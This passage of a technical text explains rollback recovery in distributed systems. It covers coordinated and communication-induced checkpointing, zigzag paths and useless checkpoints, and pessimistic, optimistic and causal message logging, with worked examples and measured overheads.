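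Koo and Toueg prevent it by using two phases for rollback as well. P asks Q to prepare, Q agrees and stops sending, and the processes return to their checkpoints only after P announces the decision. Since the channels preserve order, b1 reaches P before Q's agreement does, and P discards its effects when it restores its checkpoint. Each process rolls back at most once per run of the protocol. Here too, only the processes that would otherwise hold orphan messages take part.

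Koo and Toueg's basic protocol does not save messages in transit, so a rollback can lose them. Koo and Toueg suggest either relying on communication software that resends lost messages or changing the protocol so that no messages are in transit at the global checkpoint. The second option forces more processes to save checkpoints and roll back.

The protocol addresses transient failures, which are unlikely to recur after a restart, so it keeps only the latest permanent checkpoints. To recover from wrong decisions as well, a system would have to keep older global checkpoints. Each is consistent, so rolling back to one cannot start a domino effect.

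### The costs of coordination

The simplest way to coordinate checkpoints is to stop the whole system. In the version Elnozahy and colleagues describe, a coordinator asks every process to stop, empty its channels and save a tentative checkpoint. Once all have confirmed, the coordinator tells them to make the checkpoints permanent and resume. The table compares this with the other methods for ten processes, each with a channel to every other. The message counts follow from the protocols' rules and exclude the messages needed to collect the recorded states.

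| Method | Coordination messages | Waiting for other processes | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everyone | 27, plus any needed to empty the channels | All work stops | Two checkpoints per process during the protocol, one afterwards |
| Chandy and Lamport | 90 markers | None | One state per process, plus messages in transit |
| Lai and Yang | At most 9 signals along a tree; one bit on each program message | None | One state per process, plus message histories |
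| Mattern | 9 signals along a tree, plus a copy of each message in transit; one bit on each program message | None | One state and one counter per process, plus messages in transit |
| Koo and Toueg | 0 to 270; a number on each program message | Participants cannot send | At most two checkpoints per process |

Koo and Toueg's protocol needs no messages if the initiator has received nothing since its last checkpoint. If ten processes have all recently received messages from each other and have to take part, there are 90 dependencies, each requiring a request, a reply and a decision, so the protocol saves little. It saves the most when a few processes communicate mainly among themselves.

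Blocking can cause long delays even when it needs few messages, because every process must wait for the slowest one. If nine processes save their states in one second and the tenth takes a minute, the nine cannot send anything for most of that minute. Non-blocking methods let the nine carry on, but if the snapshot is for recovery, the system must keep the previous global checkpoint until the tenth has finished. The table's storage figures for these methods cover a single snapshot, but a system that uses the methods for recovery temporarily needs room for two.

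No protocol can guarantee both the fewest possible checkpoints and no blocking. Without blocking, some processes will therefore save states that would be unnecessary under a blocking protocol.

Closely synchronized clocks can replace the coordination messages. Elnozahy and colleagues describe a scheme in which all processes save their states at about the same time. Each process then waits for a period equal to the largest possible difference between the clocks plus the longest time needed to detect a crash. If it has detected no crash by then, it can conclude that the others have saved their states too. During the wait, processes must either stop sending messages or attach the checkpoint's number to each one, so that a receiver that has not yet saved its state does so before processing the message.

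## Zigzag paths, useless checkpoints and forced checkpoints

Coordinated checkpoints prevent the domino effect, but a process can no longer choose when to save. Processes can keep some of that freedom if they add checkpoints whenever an existing one would otherwise become useless. This requires a test for whether a checkpoint can belong to any consistent global checkpoint. Netzer and Xu (1995), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for consistent global snapshots*, proved the exact conditions for this, which had been an open problem.

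### Why happened-before is not enough

If one checkpoint happened before another in a different process, no consistent global checkpoint can contain both. Even if the checkpoints in a set are concurrent, the remaining processes may not have checkpoints that complete it. Concurrency guarantees a consistent global checkpoint only when the set already has one checkpoint from every process.

Suppose the pricing program Q serves two customers, P and R, and saves checkpoints at times 0 and 10. At time 4, Q sends R a price, x. R receives it at 5 and saves a checkpoint at 6. P saves a checkpoint at 5 and sends Q a question, y, at 6, which Q receives at 7. No chain of messages leads from either P's or R's checkpoint to the other, so the two are concurrent.

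Even so, they cannot belong to the same consistent global checkpoint, because Q saved no checkpoint between times 4 and 7. R's checkpoint includes the receipt of x, so Q's would have to come after Q sent x at time 4. P's checkpoint does not include the sending of y, so Q's would also have to come before Q received y at time 7.

### The zigzag path

A *checkpoint interval* runs from one checkpoint of a process up to its next. A *zigzag path* from checkpoint C to checkpoint D is a sequence of one or more messages that meets three conditions:

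- The process that saved C sends the first message after C.
- Each process that receives a message in the sequence, other than the last, sends the next one in the same checkpoint interval or a later one.
- The process that saved D receives the last message before D.

In a *causal path*, each process sends the next message after it has received the previous one, so information can flow from one end to the other. Every causal path is also a zigzag path, but a zigzag path also allows a process to send the next message before the previous one arrives, if both events fall in the same interval. In the example, y followed by x is a zigzag path from P's checkpoint to R's, because Q sent x and received y between the same two checkpoints. It is not a causal path, because Q sent the price in x before y arrived, so y could not have influenced it.

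Zigzag paths matter because a process cannot undo only part of an interval. If P returns to time 5, y becomes an orphan message, so Q has to go back to time 0. That also undoes the sending of x, so R has to roll back too, even though it has received no information from P.

Netzer and Xu proved that a set of checkpoints, with at most one from each process, can be part of a consistent global checkpoint if and only if no zigzag path leads from any member to itself or to another member. A single checkpoint is therefore useless exactly when a zigzag path leads from it back to itself, forming a *zigzag cycle*. A causal path can never form such a cycle, because no event happens before itself.

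A consistent global checkpoint cannot contain both ends of a zigzag path. Suppose that one, G, contains both the start of the path, C, and its end, D. The first message is sent after C, so G does not include its sending and, being consistent, cannot include its receipt. The receiver's checkpoint in G is therefore no later than the start of the interval in which the message arrived. The receiver sends the next message in that interval or a later one, so G does not include that sending either. By the same argument, G does not include the receipt of the last message on the path. But D includes that receipt, which is a contradiction.

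Conversely, suppose a set has no zigzag paths between its members. Each process with a checkpoint in the set is restored to that checkpoint, and the other processes stay in their current states. The usual rollback procedure then returns the receiver of each orphan message to its last checkpoint before the receipt. Any message a process sends after its checkpoint in the set is a one-message zigzag path from that checkpoint. If the message makes another process roll back, that process returns to the start of the interval in which it received the message, so every send this undoes took place in that interval or later and extends the path. The procedure could therefore roll a process back past its checkpoint in the set only if a zigzag path led to that checkpoint from some member. Since there are no such paths, the procedure ends in a consistent global checkpoint that contains the whole set.

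### The useless checkpoints of P and Q

In the earlier example of the domino effect, P and Q exchanged five messages and each saved two checkpoints after the start. Each of these four checkpoints lies on a zigzag cycle of two messages.

| Useless checkpoint | Message sent after it | Message received before it | Interval that links the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (time 3) | m2, received by P at 5 | m1, sent by P at 1 | P's, from 0 to 6 |
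| P1 (time 6) | m3, received by Q at 8 | m2, sent by Q at 4 | Q's, from 3 to 9 |
| Q2 (time 9) | m4, received by P at 11 | m3, sent by P at 7 | P's, from 6 to 12 |
| P2 (time 12) | m5, received by Q at 14 | m4, sent by Q at 10 | Q's, from 9 onwards |

The table also shows why an extra checkpoint for Q at time 12 would have stopped the cascade, while extra ones at 3.5 and 6.5 would not. Only the checkpoint at 12 separates a linked send and receive, which breaks a cycle.

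None of the four checkpoints was useless when its process saved it. Q1 became useless at time 5, when P received m2 without having saved its state since sending m1. Until then, P could have prevented this by saving its state. The receiver of a message therefore has the last chance to prevent a cycle, just before it processes the message.

Some checkpoints that are not useless become unnecessary as the computation advances. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, N processes that save independently never need to keep more than N(N + 1)/2 checkpoints, which is 3 for two processes and 55 for ten.

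### Forced checkpoints and the index rule

In *communication-induced checkpointing*, each process saves *local* checkpoints on its own schedule, but must also save a *forced* checkpoint before processing certain messages. Processes attach a little information to the messages they already send, and the receiver uses it to decide whether to save a forced checkpoint. This requires no separate coordination messages.

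Under Russell's rule, a process saves its state between a send and the next receive. This makes every zigzag path causal, so no zigzag cycle can form, and messages don't have to carry extra information. But the rule requires these saves even when no other process has a checkpoint that needs protecting.

Briatico, Ciuffoletti and Simoncini proposed a rule in 1984 that takes the other processes' checkpoints into account. Alvisi, Elnozahy and colleagues (1999), in *An Analysis of Communication-Induced Checkpointing*, describe it as follows:

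1. Each process keeps a counter that starts at 0. It adds 1 whenever it saves a local checkpoint and gives the checkpoint the new number.
2. It attaches the current value of its counter to every message it sends.
3. If a message arrives with a number higher than the receiver's counter, the receiver raises its counter to that number and saves a forced checkpoint with the same number before it processes the message.

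The table applies the rule to P and Q, whose initial checkpoints have the number 0.

| Message | Number attached | Receiver's counter on arrival | Forced checkpoint | Matching local checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 0 | 0 (Q) | none | |
| m2 | 1 | 0 (P) | P at 5, number 1 | Q1 |
| m3 | 2 | 1 (Q) | Q at 8, number 2 | P1 |
| m4 | 3 | 2 (P) | P at 11, number 3 | Q2 |
| m5 | 4 | 3 (Q) | Q at 14, number 4 | P2 |

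When P fails at time 16, it returns to P2, and Q returns to the forced checkpoint it saved just before processing m5. P loses four units of work and Q loses two, whereas both lost all sixteen without the rule. The rule adds four forced checkpoints to the four local ones. No protocol could keep all four local checkpoints from being useless with fewer forced ones, because each of the four cycles needs a separate checkpoint. P has to save one between times 1 and 5 and another between 7 and 11, and Q has to save one between 4 and 8 and another between 10 and 14.

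Checkpoints with the same number are always consistent. Suppose P sends a message after saving checkpoint 4. The message carries at least the number 4, so Q's counter must reach 4 before Q processes it. Q's checkpoint 4 therefore cannot include the receipt. If Q's counter jumped past 4, its first checkpoint with a higher number replaces the missing one. This holds whatever order messages arrive in. Lai and Yang's snapshot algorithm, which colors processes white or red, uses the same idea for a single snapshot, with one bit instead of a counter.

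The rule limits rollback by checkpoint number, not by time. If a process whose counter is 3 fails after working for an hour without saving, the others may have to go back as far as their first checkpoints numbered 3 or higher, which may also be an hour old.

### Attempts to force fewer checkpoints

The index rule sometimes forces a process to save a checkpoint when there is no risk of a cycle. For example, a process that has sent nothing since its last checkpoint cannot link an arriving message to an earlier send. Hélary, Mostefaoui, Netzer and Raynal therefore proposed forcing a checkpoint only if the process has already sent a message in its current interval and the arriving message carries a higher number than the sent one. If the receiver doesn't save, it still adopts the higher number. Checkpoint numbers then always increase along a zigzag path, so a cycle is impossible because it would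 require a checkpoint's number to be lower than itself.

Their most refined version also attaches to each message what the sender knows about the other processes' counters and checkpoints. Suppose Q has sent R a message and then receives one with a higher number. Q may not need to save if it learns that R's counter has already reached that number, because R's next checkpoint will have a higher one anyway. Q must still save if the arriving message completes a causal chain that began in Q's current interval and passed through a checkpoint. In the example, m1 and m2 form such a chain, from P through Q1 and back to P.

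Tsai, Wang and Kuo (1999) show by counterexample, in *Evaluations of domino-free communication-induced checkpointing protocols*, that a protocol with a more selective condition for forcing checkpoints does not always save less often. One protocol forces a checkpoint in certain situations when the arriving number is higher than the one already sent, and a less selective protocol also does so when the numbers are equal. On the same pattern of messages, the more selective protocol forces two checkpoints and the other only one, because the other's early, seemingly unnecessary checkpoint prevents two later ones.

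Tsai and colleagues used the same pattern to prove that no protocol that must decide without knowing future messages can be optimal for every run. Saving early is best if the dangerous message later arrives but wasteful if it does not, and the two runs are identical up to the decision. However, within one family of protocols that number checkpoints in the same way, a more selective condition never forces more checkpoints than a less selective one, provided it is at least as selective as the simpler rule of Hélary and his co-authors.

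Making the condition too selective can also break the protocol. Luo and Manivannan's FINE protocol of 2009 avoided some forced checkpoints when the receiver knew of no cycle that the message would complete. Garcia, Vieira and Buzato showed in *A Rollback in the History of Communication-Induced Checkpointing* (2017) that a later message can complete a cycle that the protocol does not detect, so FINE and a variant of it allow useless checkpoints. Their result makes the refined protocol of Hélary and his co-authors, along with a variant that raises its counters less often, once again the most efficient in this family. The paper leaves open whether either can be improved.

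### Rollback-dependency trackability

Even when a system has no useless checkpoints, it can be hard to determine which ones form a consistent global checkpoint. Wang (1997) studied how to find the earliest and latest consistent global checkpoints that contain a chosen set of local checkpoints, in *Consistent global checkpoints that contain a given set of local checkpoints*. He introduced *rollback-dependency trackability*, a stronger property than the absence of useless checkpoints, which makes these problems easier to solve.

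The property concerns a *dependency vector*, a list with one entry for each process. Each process keeps a vector that records, for every other process, the latest checkpoint interval its own state depends on. It attaches the vector to its messages, and the receiver keeps the higher value for each entry. *Theoretical analysis for communication-induced checkpointing protocols with rollback-dependency trackability* (Tsai, Kuo and Wang, 1998) defines the property as holding when such a vector can track every rollback dependency between checkpoints while the system runs. Because vectors travel with messages, they record only causal paths, so wherever a zigzag path connects two checkpoints, the property requires a causal path between them too.

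The example with P, Q and R lacks this property, although none of its checkpoints is useless. R's vector at time 6 shows that R depends on Q's first interval, so R's checkpoint needs Q's checkpoint from time 10. P's checkpoint from time 5 does not fit with these two, even though R's vector shows no dependence on P, because Q's checkpoint includes the receipt of y, which P sent after time 5.

If Q had saved just before receiving y, the zigzag path would have disappeared and R's vector would have been reliable. When the property holds, a process can read the earliest compatible global checkpoint from the vector saved with its own checkpoint. For every other process on which it depends, it takes the checkpoint that closes the interval recorded in the vector, and for the rest it takes the initial checkpoint. The property also rules out useless checkpoints, because a zigzag cycle would need a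 matching causal cycle, which is impossible. Russell's rule guarantees the property because it leaves only causal paths.

### What happened when processes used these protocols

Supporters of communication-induced checkpointing expected it to scale better than coordinated checkpointing, because it needed no global coordination, and to let processes save when they had little state to store. Alvisi and colleagues found no published measurements to support this, so they built and tested three protocols. One used the index rule, another was the refined protocol of Hélary and his co-authors, and the third, by Baldoni, Quaglia and Ciciani, detected message patterns that might become zigzag cycles and broke them early.

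The tests ran four computation-heavy programs, typical of fluid dynamics, on four workstations. Processes saved local checkpoints at random intervals averaging 360 or 480 seconds. The table gives the average number of checkpoints per process for the 360-second setting.

| Program | Local checkpoints | Forced: index rule | Forced: Hélary and co-authors | Forced: Baldoni and co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
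| BT | 6 | 15 | 14 | 63 |
| CG | 5 | 11 | 12 | 24 |
| LU | 4 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| SP | 5 | 11 | 11 | 43 |

Processes saved at least twice as many forced checkpoints as local ones in every test, so arriving messages set the timing of most saves. The refined protocol did no better than the index rule on these programs. The protocol that looked for patterns did worst because many suspected cycles were harmless, and several processes often saved checkpoints to break the same cycle. Alvisi and colleagues put the overhead at between 5 and 40 per cent of the running time, partly because a process that slowed down to save also delayed others waiting for its results.

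To study larger systems, Alvisi and colleagues built a simulator, checked it against the measurements for four processes and ran it with 4, 8 and 16. In one simulation, each process sent about 10 messages to random partners between local checkpoints. In another, each sent about 500 messages at regular intervals to two fixed neighbours. Processes saved about 119 local checkpoints in the first simulation and 118 in the second. In both, the number of forced checkpoints per process grew almost linearly with the number of processes. It stayed below 200 with light, random traffic, but the plot for heavy, regular traffic has a scale reaching 5,000.

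The index rule suggests why the number grows. The highest counter value rises only when some process saves a local checkpoint, and no process saves twice under the same counter value. If n processes each save L local checkpoints, each can therefore have at most (n − 1)L forced ones. Frequent messages spread each new counter value quickly and push the total towards that limit. The limit is three forced checkpoints for each local one with four processes, where the measured ratio was between 2.2 and 2.5, and fifteen with sixteen processes. Under coordinated checkpointing, by contrast, each process saves at most once per global checkpoint, however many processes there are.

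These results weakened both arguments for the method, at least for programs that communicate often and regularly. The number of forced checkpoints also depended on the program, its messages and the number of processes, which made storage needs hard to plan. Alvisi and colleagues stressed that their findings might not apply to other programs. Only the four-process results came from real machines.

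Part of the overhead came from saving local checkpoints on a schedule that ignored the forced ones. Alvisi and colleagues tried skipping a scheduled checkpoint if the process had saved a forced one within the last 90 seconds. For BT under the index rule, this reduced the average from 6 local and 15 forced checkpoints to 3 local and 7 forced. In the example with P and Q, skipping a local checkpoint within two time units of a forced one would eliminate P1 and P2, which would also eliminate the forced checkpoints before m3 and m5. The processes would save four checkpoints instead of eight, but after P's failure at time 16, P would lose five units of work instead of four, and Q seven instead of two.

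When the system writes checkpoints to disk in the background, a process can keep working and may send a message before its own checkpoint is saved. That message may force the receiver to save a matching checkpoint, which may be useless if the sender crashes before its own checkpoint is on disk. The sender can avoid this by holding its messages until the write finishes, but that adds delay. Alvisi and colleagues accepted the risk because crashes are rare.

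## Message logging and the assumption of piecewise determinism

In the methods described so far, if a rollback undoes the sending of a message, the receiver has to roll back too. Message logging avoids this by restoring only the failed process and giving it the same messages again in the same order, so that it repeats its lost work and sends what it sent before. Once it has sent a message again, the receiver's copy is no longer an orphan.

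### Replaying one process

Suppose P orders parts, Q prices them and R notifies Q of price changes. All three save checkpoints at time 0. P then sends Q message a, a question about a part that costs 40 euros, and R sends Q message b, a notice that the price is rising to 45.

- At 2, Q processes a. At 3, it sends P the answer, c: 40 euros.
- At 4, Q processes b.
- At 5, P receives c.
- At 6, Q crashes.
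- At 8, P is due to order the part from a supplier outside the system.

With checkpoints alone, Q returns to time 0, c becomes an orphan message, and P has to return to time 0 too. With a log, as Johnson (1989) describes in *Distributed System Fault Tolerance Using Message Logging and Checkpointing*, the system loads Q's checkpoint onto any available machine and feeds Q the logged messages, first a and then b. Q works out the price of 40 euros again and resends c. Either P's side has to recognise the second c as a duplicate and ignore it, or Q's side has to hold it back. P loses no work. Replay also tends to run faster than the original execution, because the process doesn't have to wait for messages to arrive.

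The order of the messages matters as much as their content. If the restored Q processed b first, it would answer 45 euros, and P would hold an answer that the restored Q never sent. P would then be an *orphan process*, one whose state depends on an event that has been undone or that nobody can reproduce.

### Determinants and piecewise determinism

Replay relies on *piecewise determinism*, the assumption that a process is deterministic between nondeterministic events and that the system can identify and record all of those events. Receiving a message is nondeterministic because the network and the scheduler affect which message comes next. The process's starting state and the events before a send fully determine that send, so sending a message is deterministic.

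The record needed to reproduce a nondeterministic event is its *determinant*. *Message Logging* (Alvisi and Marzullo, 1998) uses four items for the receipt of a message: the sender, the number the sender gave the message, the receiver, and the message's place in the order in which the receiver processed its messages. Message a has the determinant (P, 1, Q, 1), and message b has (R, 1, Q, 2). The message's content is not essential, because the processes could in principle regenerate it from their initial states and the determinants. Storing the content makes this unnecessary.

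Replay reproduces the lost state only up to the first event whose determinant is missing. Suppose Q also reads the clock and adds 5 euros to any price it quotes in the evening. If the system records only messages, Q may receive a and b in the right order during replay and still answer 45 euros, because it is now evening. The new c has the same number as the old one, so P's side discards it as a duplicate. P continues with a price of 40 euros while Q's state shows 45, and the recovery procedure does not detect the difference.

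A recovery system therefore has to deal with every source of nondeterminism in a program. Elnozahy and colleagues divide calls to the operating system into three classes:

- Some calls always return the same result, such as the identity of the process's owner. The system does not need to log them.
- Others ask about the environment, such as the time of day. The system logs the result and supplies it during replay instead of making the call again. It could treat a language model's reply this way too, if it records the reply.
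- Others change the environment, for example by allocating memory or creating a process. The system has to log them and also repeat them, and making them return the same values the second time can be very complex.

Interrupts and threads are harder to replay. An interrupt has to occur at the same point in the program as before, so some systems count the instructions between interrupts and log the counts. One implementation did this with less than 6 per cent overhead. When threads share memory, replay has to repeat the order in which they accessed it. Systems that support this supply their own locks and log each use of them, but replay may be impossible if a programmer forgets to use a lock.

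### The no-orphans condition

Alvisi and Marzullo derived the condition under which a crash can never create an orphan process. For a nondeterministic event e, let Depend(e) be the set of processes whose state depends on e, according to the happened-before relation. Let Log(e) be the set of processes that hold a copy of e's determinant in memory. The condition is that, for every event e whose determinant is not yet on stable storage,

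Depend(e) ⊆ Log(e).

Each process that depends on e must hold a copy of e's determinant. If all the processes holding copies crash, the determinant is lost, but every process that depends on e has also crashed, so no survivor is an orphan. If some process depends on e without holding a copy, a crash of exactly those processes that do hold copies would make it an orphan.

If the system must survive at most f simultaneous crashes, f + 1 copies in the memories of different processes are as good as a copy on stable storage, because at least one copy survives.

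The condition protects only against losing determinants in a crash. If Q makes a wrong decision, replaying the complete log would repeat the mistake, and P would have to roll back even if every determinant had been saved. The log would still be useful, because the system could replay Q from an old checkpoint and stop just before the mistake, without needing a checkpoint from that moment.

### Pessimistic logging

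*Pessimistic logging* is designed for crashes at any moment, so it stores each determinant before anything can depend on the event. In the strictest form, Q cannot begin processing message a until the determinant is on stable storage. A more relaxed form lets Q process a immediately, but the determinant must be stored before Q sends message c.

Both forms meet the no-orphans condition. In the strict form, no process depends on an event whose determinant has not been stored. In the relaxed form, only the receiver depends on such an event, and it holds the determinant.

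In the example, Q stores the determinant for a between times 2 and 3. After Q crashes at 6, it replays a and sends c again, and P is unaffected. Q may not have stored anything about b, but it has sent nothing since processing b, so no other process depends on b. However, if Q was responsible for logging the content of its incoming messages, b itself may be lost, which matters if the programs assume a reliable network. b cannot be lost this way if R keeps a copy.

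After a crash, only the failed process rolls back, and only to its latest checkpoint, so the system can delete all the older ones. However, processes repeatedly wait for storage even when nothing fails. Early systems reduced these waits with special hardware, such as memory that kept its contents without power, or a bus that automatically copied every message to a backup machine.

### Sender-based logging

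*Sender-based logging* avoids the disk by using the sender's memory as the log. Johnson implemented a pessimistic version, which handles message a as follows:

1. P keeps a copy of a in its own memory when it sends the message.
2. Q processes a and returns an acknowledgement saying that a was the first message it processed.
3. P adds this number to its copy and confirms that it has done so.
4. Q may now send messages of its own, including c.

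Q can work out the price while steps 2 and 3 are under way, and has to wait only if it is ready to send before P's confirmation arrives. If Q crashes, P and R resend their copies of a and b, with the numbers that give the order in which Q received them.

The method tolerates only one failure at a time. If P and Q crash together, the order in which Q processed a is lost with P's memory. The method also cannot handle nondeterministic events inside a process, such as reading the clock, because they have no sender to record them.

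Keeping the content at the sender is useful in other kinds of logging too. P can make its copy after the message has left, so copying does not delay delivery. The same copy can also serve as the one the communication software keeps in case it has to resend the message.

### Optimistic logging

*Optimistic logging* assumes that the determinants will usually reach stable storage before a crash. Q sends c without waiting and writes its determinants to disk later, in batches. Strom and Yemini introduced this approach in the mid-1980s and described it in a patent filed in 1985, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*.

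Suppose Q crashes at time 6 before writing the determinant for a. Only Q held that determinant, but P depends on it through c, so P is now an orphan and has to return to a state from before time 5. Q may then process b first and quote 45 euros. P can accept that answer because its restored state doesn't include the other one.

Optimistic logging therefore breaks the no-orphans condition temporarily and guarantees only that the condition holds again by the time recovery is complete, once every orphan has rolled back. In Strom and Yemini's design, each message carries a dependency vector that tracks individual message receipts instead of checkpoint intervals. The system uses these vectors to find the orphans after a crash.

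The effects of a crash can spread to other processes, but they do not start a domino effect. In Strom and Yemini's design, each process has a latest state for which all the events it depends on are in the log, and it never rolls back further than the last checkpoint before that state. In *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing*, Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved that any system with message logging always has a single most recent recoverable state. This state never moves backwards, and the domino effect is impossible if the system eventually logs every message.

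A process may have to return to a checkpoint older than its latest one, so the system has to keep several checkpoints, along with the messages received since the oldest. Johnson's optimistic method uses both checkpoints and logs to find the most recent recoverable state. If a process has saved a checkpoint since receiving a message, that message may not need to be logged.

### Causal logging

*Causal logging* avoids both the waits and the orphans by sending determinants along with messages. When Q sends c at time 3, it attaches the determinant for a, which P stores in its own memory before processing c. When Q crashes at 6, P tells the recovering Q that a came first, so Q quotes 40 euros again.

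The determinant for b is lost, because Q had not sent anything since processing b. Q may therefore process b at a different point after it restarts, but no other process depends on when Q first processed it. If P crashes along with Q, the determinant for a may be lost too, but then no surviving process depends on it. The no-orphans condition holds because every message arrives with the determinants that its receiver comes to depend on.

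Elnozahy and Zwaenepoel's *Manetho* combined this idea with sender-based logging of message content. Each process keeps an *antecedence graph*, a history of all the nondeterministic events that its state depends on. Attaching the whole graph to every message could add too much overhead, so a process sends only the parts that the receiver does not already have.

Family-Based Logging, which Alvisi and Marzullo treat as another case of causal logging, stops passing on a determinant once enough processes hold it. If the system must survive only one crash at a time, the determinant for a is safe once both Q and P have it, so P need not attach it to its own messages.

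A failed process goes back only to its latest checkpoint, as in pessimistic logging. But recovery is harder because the process has to collect determinants from other processes' memory and message content from the senders, some of which may also have crashed.

### Output commit

P's order to the supplier at time 8 is an output to the outside world, which cannot roll back. *Output commit* means delaying such an output until the state that produced it can no longer be undone. With logging, the system can release the output once every determinant that this state depends on is on stable storage. For P's order, these are the determinants for a and c. The table shows what remains to be done at time 8 if Q has not crashed.

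| Method | What the system still has to store | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated checkpoints only | A global checkpoint that includes P's receipt of c | All the processes taking part in the checkpoint |
| Pessimistic logging | At most the determinant for c | P |
| Optimistic logging | Any of the two determinants not yet written | P and Q |
| Causal logging | Both determinants, which P already holds | P |

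Under pessimistic logging, Q did part of the waiting before it sent c. Under causal logging, processes wait only when there is an output, and P can finish the work without contacting anyone. Under optimistic logging, P has to wait for Q's next scheduled write or ask Q to write immediately. In a larger system, P may have to ask many processes.

Even an acknowledgement can be an output. Strom and Yemini note in their patent that when a device sends data into the system, the system's reply lets the device discard the data. The system must therefore withhold the reply until it has logged the data, and a device that expects a quick reply may time out. Strom and Yemini solve this by splitting the acknowledgement in two. The first lets the device send the next message, and the second, sent later, lets it discard the data.

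### Measured costs

Johnson tested both of his methods on the V-System, a distributed operating system, without special hardware. Sender-based logging slowed programs by just under 16 per cent at worst and by 2 per cent or less on average. Optimistic logging slowed them by just under 4 per cent at worst and sometimes by much less than 1 per cent.

In *Egida*, from the late 1990s, Rao, Alvisi and Vin compared five protocols on four workstations joined by a 100-megabit network. They ran the four computation-heavy programs that Alvisi and colleagues also used to test forced checkpoints. Each process saved a checkpoint every five minutes, and a file server provided the stable storage. The table gives the reported percentage increase in running time when nothing failed.

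| Program | Pessimistic, at the receiver | Pessimistic, at the sender, determinants on disk | Pessimistic, at the sender, determinants in other processes' memory | Optimistic | Causal, with later copies on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | 33.1 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CG | 109.4 | 25.2 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| LU | 114.1 | 48.4 | 80.3 | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| SP | 27.9 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

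The figures for BT would be about two points higher if measured against the base running time that Rao and colleagues list for it, but the ranking would not change.

How much waiting slows a program depends heavily on how often the program communicates. Each LU process sent 26 messages a second, compared with 7 for BT and SP, and logging at the receiver more than doubled LU's running time. Keeping determinants in memory was not always faster than using a disk, because each process had to wait for acknowledgements from the others. LU also showed the largest gap between optimistic and causal logging, which Rao and colleagues attributed to processing the attached determinants.

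The ranking changed when processes crashed. For CG, logging at the receiver gave the fastest recovery, at 146 seconds after one crash and 147 after three simultaneous ones. Optimistic logging took 160 and 161 seconds. The two sender-based pessimistic protocols and the causal one took about 170 seconds after one crash but about 200 after three. When several processes fail, the messages in their memories are lost, so a recovering process repeatedly has to wait until another has recovered far enough to resend the next message. In *The Cost of Recovery in Message Logging Protocols*, Rao, Alvisi and Vin describe the choice as a complex trade-off. Optimistic protocols perform well with and without failures but are difficult to implement and can create orphans.

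These measurements come from old machines and from programs that mostly compute. The Egida tests also did not measure how long outputs had to wait, and Elnozahy and colleagues consider fast output the main reason to use logging. Logging originally appealed to designers because it let processes save checkpoints independently without risking a domino effect. As networks became faster and disks did not keep up, coordinating checkpoints took little time compared with writing them, and fast output became the stronger argument for logging. A system that combines the two methods has the simple recovery of coordinated checkpoints and the fast output of logging, and its senders can keep their logs only in memory.

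All the commercial logging systems that Elnozahy and colleagues knew of used pessimistic logging rather than optimistic or causal logging, because it makes recovery simpler.

A more recent system, *HyCoR* (2021), uses checkpoints and replay to protect server programs running in containers (isolated packages of software). On average it delays replies to clients by less than a millisecond and recovers in less than a second. Its overhead stayed below 59 per cent on eight real-world benchmarks, provided the programs contained no *data races*, in which threads access the same memory with nothing enforcing an order. Data races are nondeterministic events that the log does not record, but HyCoR tries to recover despite them and usually succeeds if they are rare.

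## Finding every process that a rollback orphans

Under optimistic logging, a crash can orphan other processes, and recovery has to find all of them, including those that never received a message from the crashed process. If P sends Q a message that depends on an event, Q then sends a message to R, and P crashes and loses the event, R depends on the lost event through Q even though P and R have no record of each other.

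### Direct and transitive tracking

Johnson divides the execution of a process into *state intervals*. Each message a process receives starts a new interval, and the interval's number is the number of messages received so far. Within an interval the process is deterministic. A process that depends on another's interval 6 also depends on its intervals 1 to 5, so it only needs to record the highest interval number for each process. These numbers form its dependency vector. Wang studied vectors of the same form that counted checkpoint intervals instead.

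Processes can keep their vectors up to date in two ways:

- With *direct tracking*, each message carries one number, the sender's current interval. The receiver keeps the highest number it has received from each sender. Indirect dependencies have to be worked out after a failure.
- With *transitive tracking*, which Strom and Yemini used, each message carries the sender's whole vector. The receiver compares it with its own, keeps the higher number for each process, and then adds 1 to its own entry because the message has started a new interval.

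In this example, four processes have vectors with entries in the order P, Q, R, S. A 0 means either no dependence or dependence on a process's initial state, which the system can always restore. P receives six messages from outside the system. It sends a message to S in its interval 2 and to Q in each of its intervals 3 to 6. Q sends a message to S in its interval 1 and to R in each of its intervals 2 and 4.

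After the message from P, S's vector is (2, 0, 0, 1). Q's message then arrives with the vector (3, 1, 0, 0), because a message from P's interval 3 started Q's interval 1. S merges the two vectors by taking the higher number for each process, which gives (3, 1, 0, 1), and then adds 1 to its own entry to get (3, 1, 0, 2).

P now crashes in interval 6, before the determinant of its sixth message is written to disk. It can restore its state only up to interval 5, and it announces that number to the other processes.

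| Process | Vector with direct tracking | Vector with transitive tracking | Orphan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (6, 4, 0, 0) | (6, 4, 0, 0) | yes |
| R | (0, 4, 2, 0) | (6, 4, 2, 0) | yes |
| S | (2, 1, 0, 2) | (3, 1, 0, 2) | no |

With transitive tracking, each process compares the entry for P in its vector with the announced 5. Q and R both have a 6, so they are orphans, even though P never sent R a message. Q returns to its interval 3, when its vector was (5, 3, 0, 0), and R returns to its interval 1, when its vector was (4, 2, 1, 0). S has a 3, so it carries on.

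With direct tracking, the announcement alone does not show that R is an orphan, because R's entry for P is 0. Recovery must first establish that Q has to return to interval 3, and then find that R depends on Q's interval 4. Johnson's test for this arranges the vectors in a square matrix with one row per process, so the diagonal holds each process's own interval. The combination is consistent if no number in a column is higher than the diagonal number in that column. When P returns to 5, Q's 6 in P's column is too high, so Q must return to 3. R's 4 in Q's column is then too high. Once R returns to 1, the combination is consistent. The matrix does not need indirect entries, because Q's row already contains the dependence on P that R acquired through Q.

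Direct tracking adds less overhead while nothing fails, but recovery needs the records of several processes to find the orphans. Transitive tracking lets each process check whether it is an orphan, but messages must carry a vector with one entry per process. An ordinary message on the V-System, where Johnson tested his methods, was 32 bytes long. At four bytes per entry, a vector for eight processes would have doubled the message's size.

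### Incarnation numbers

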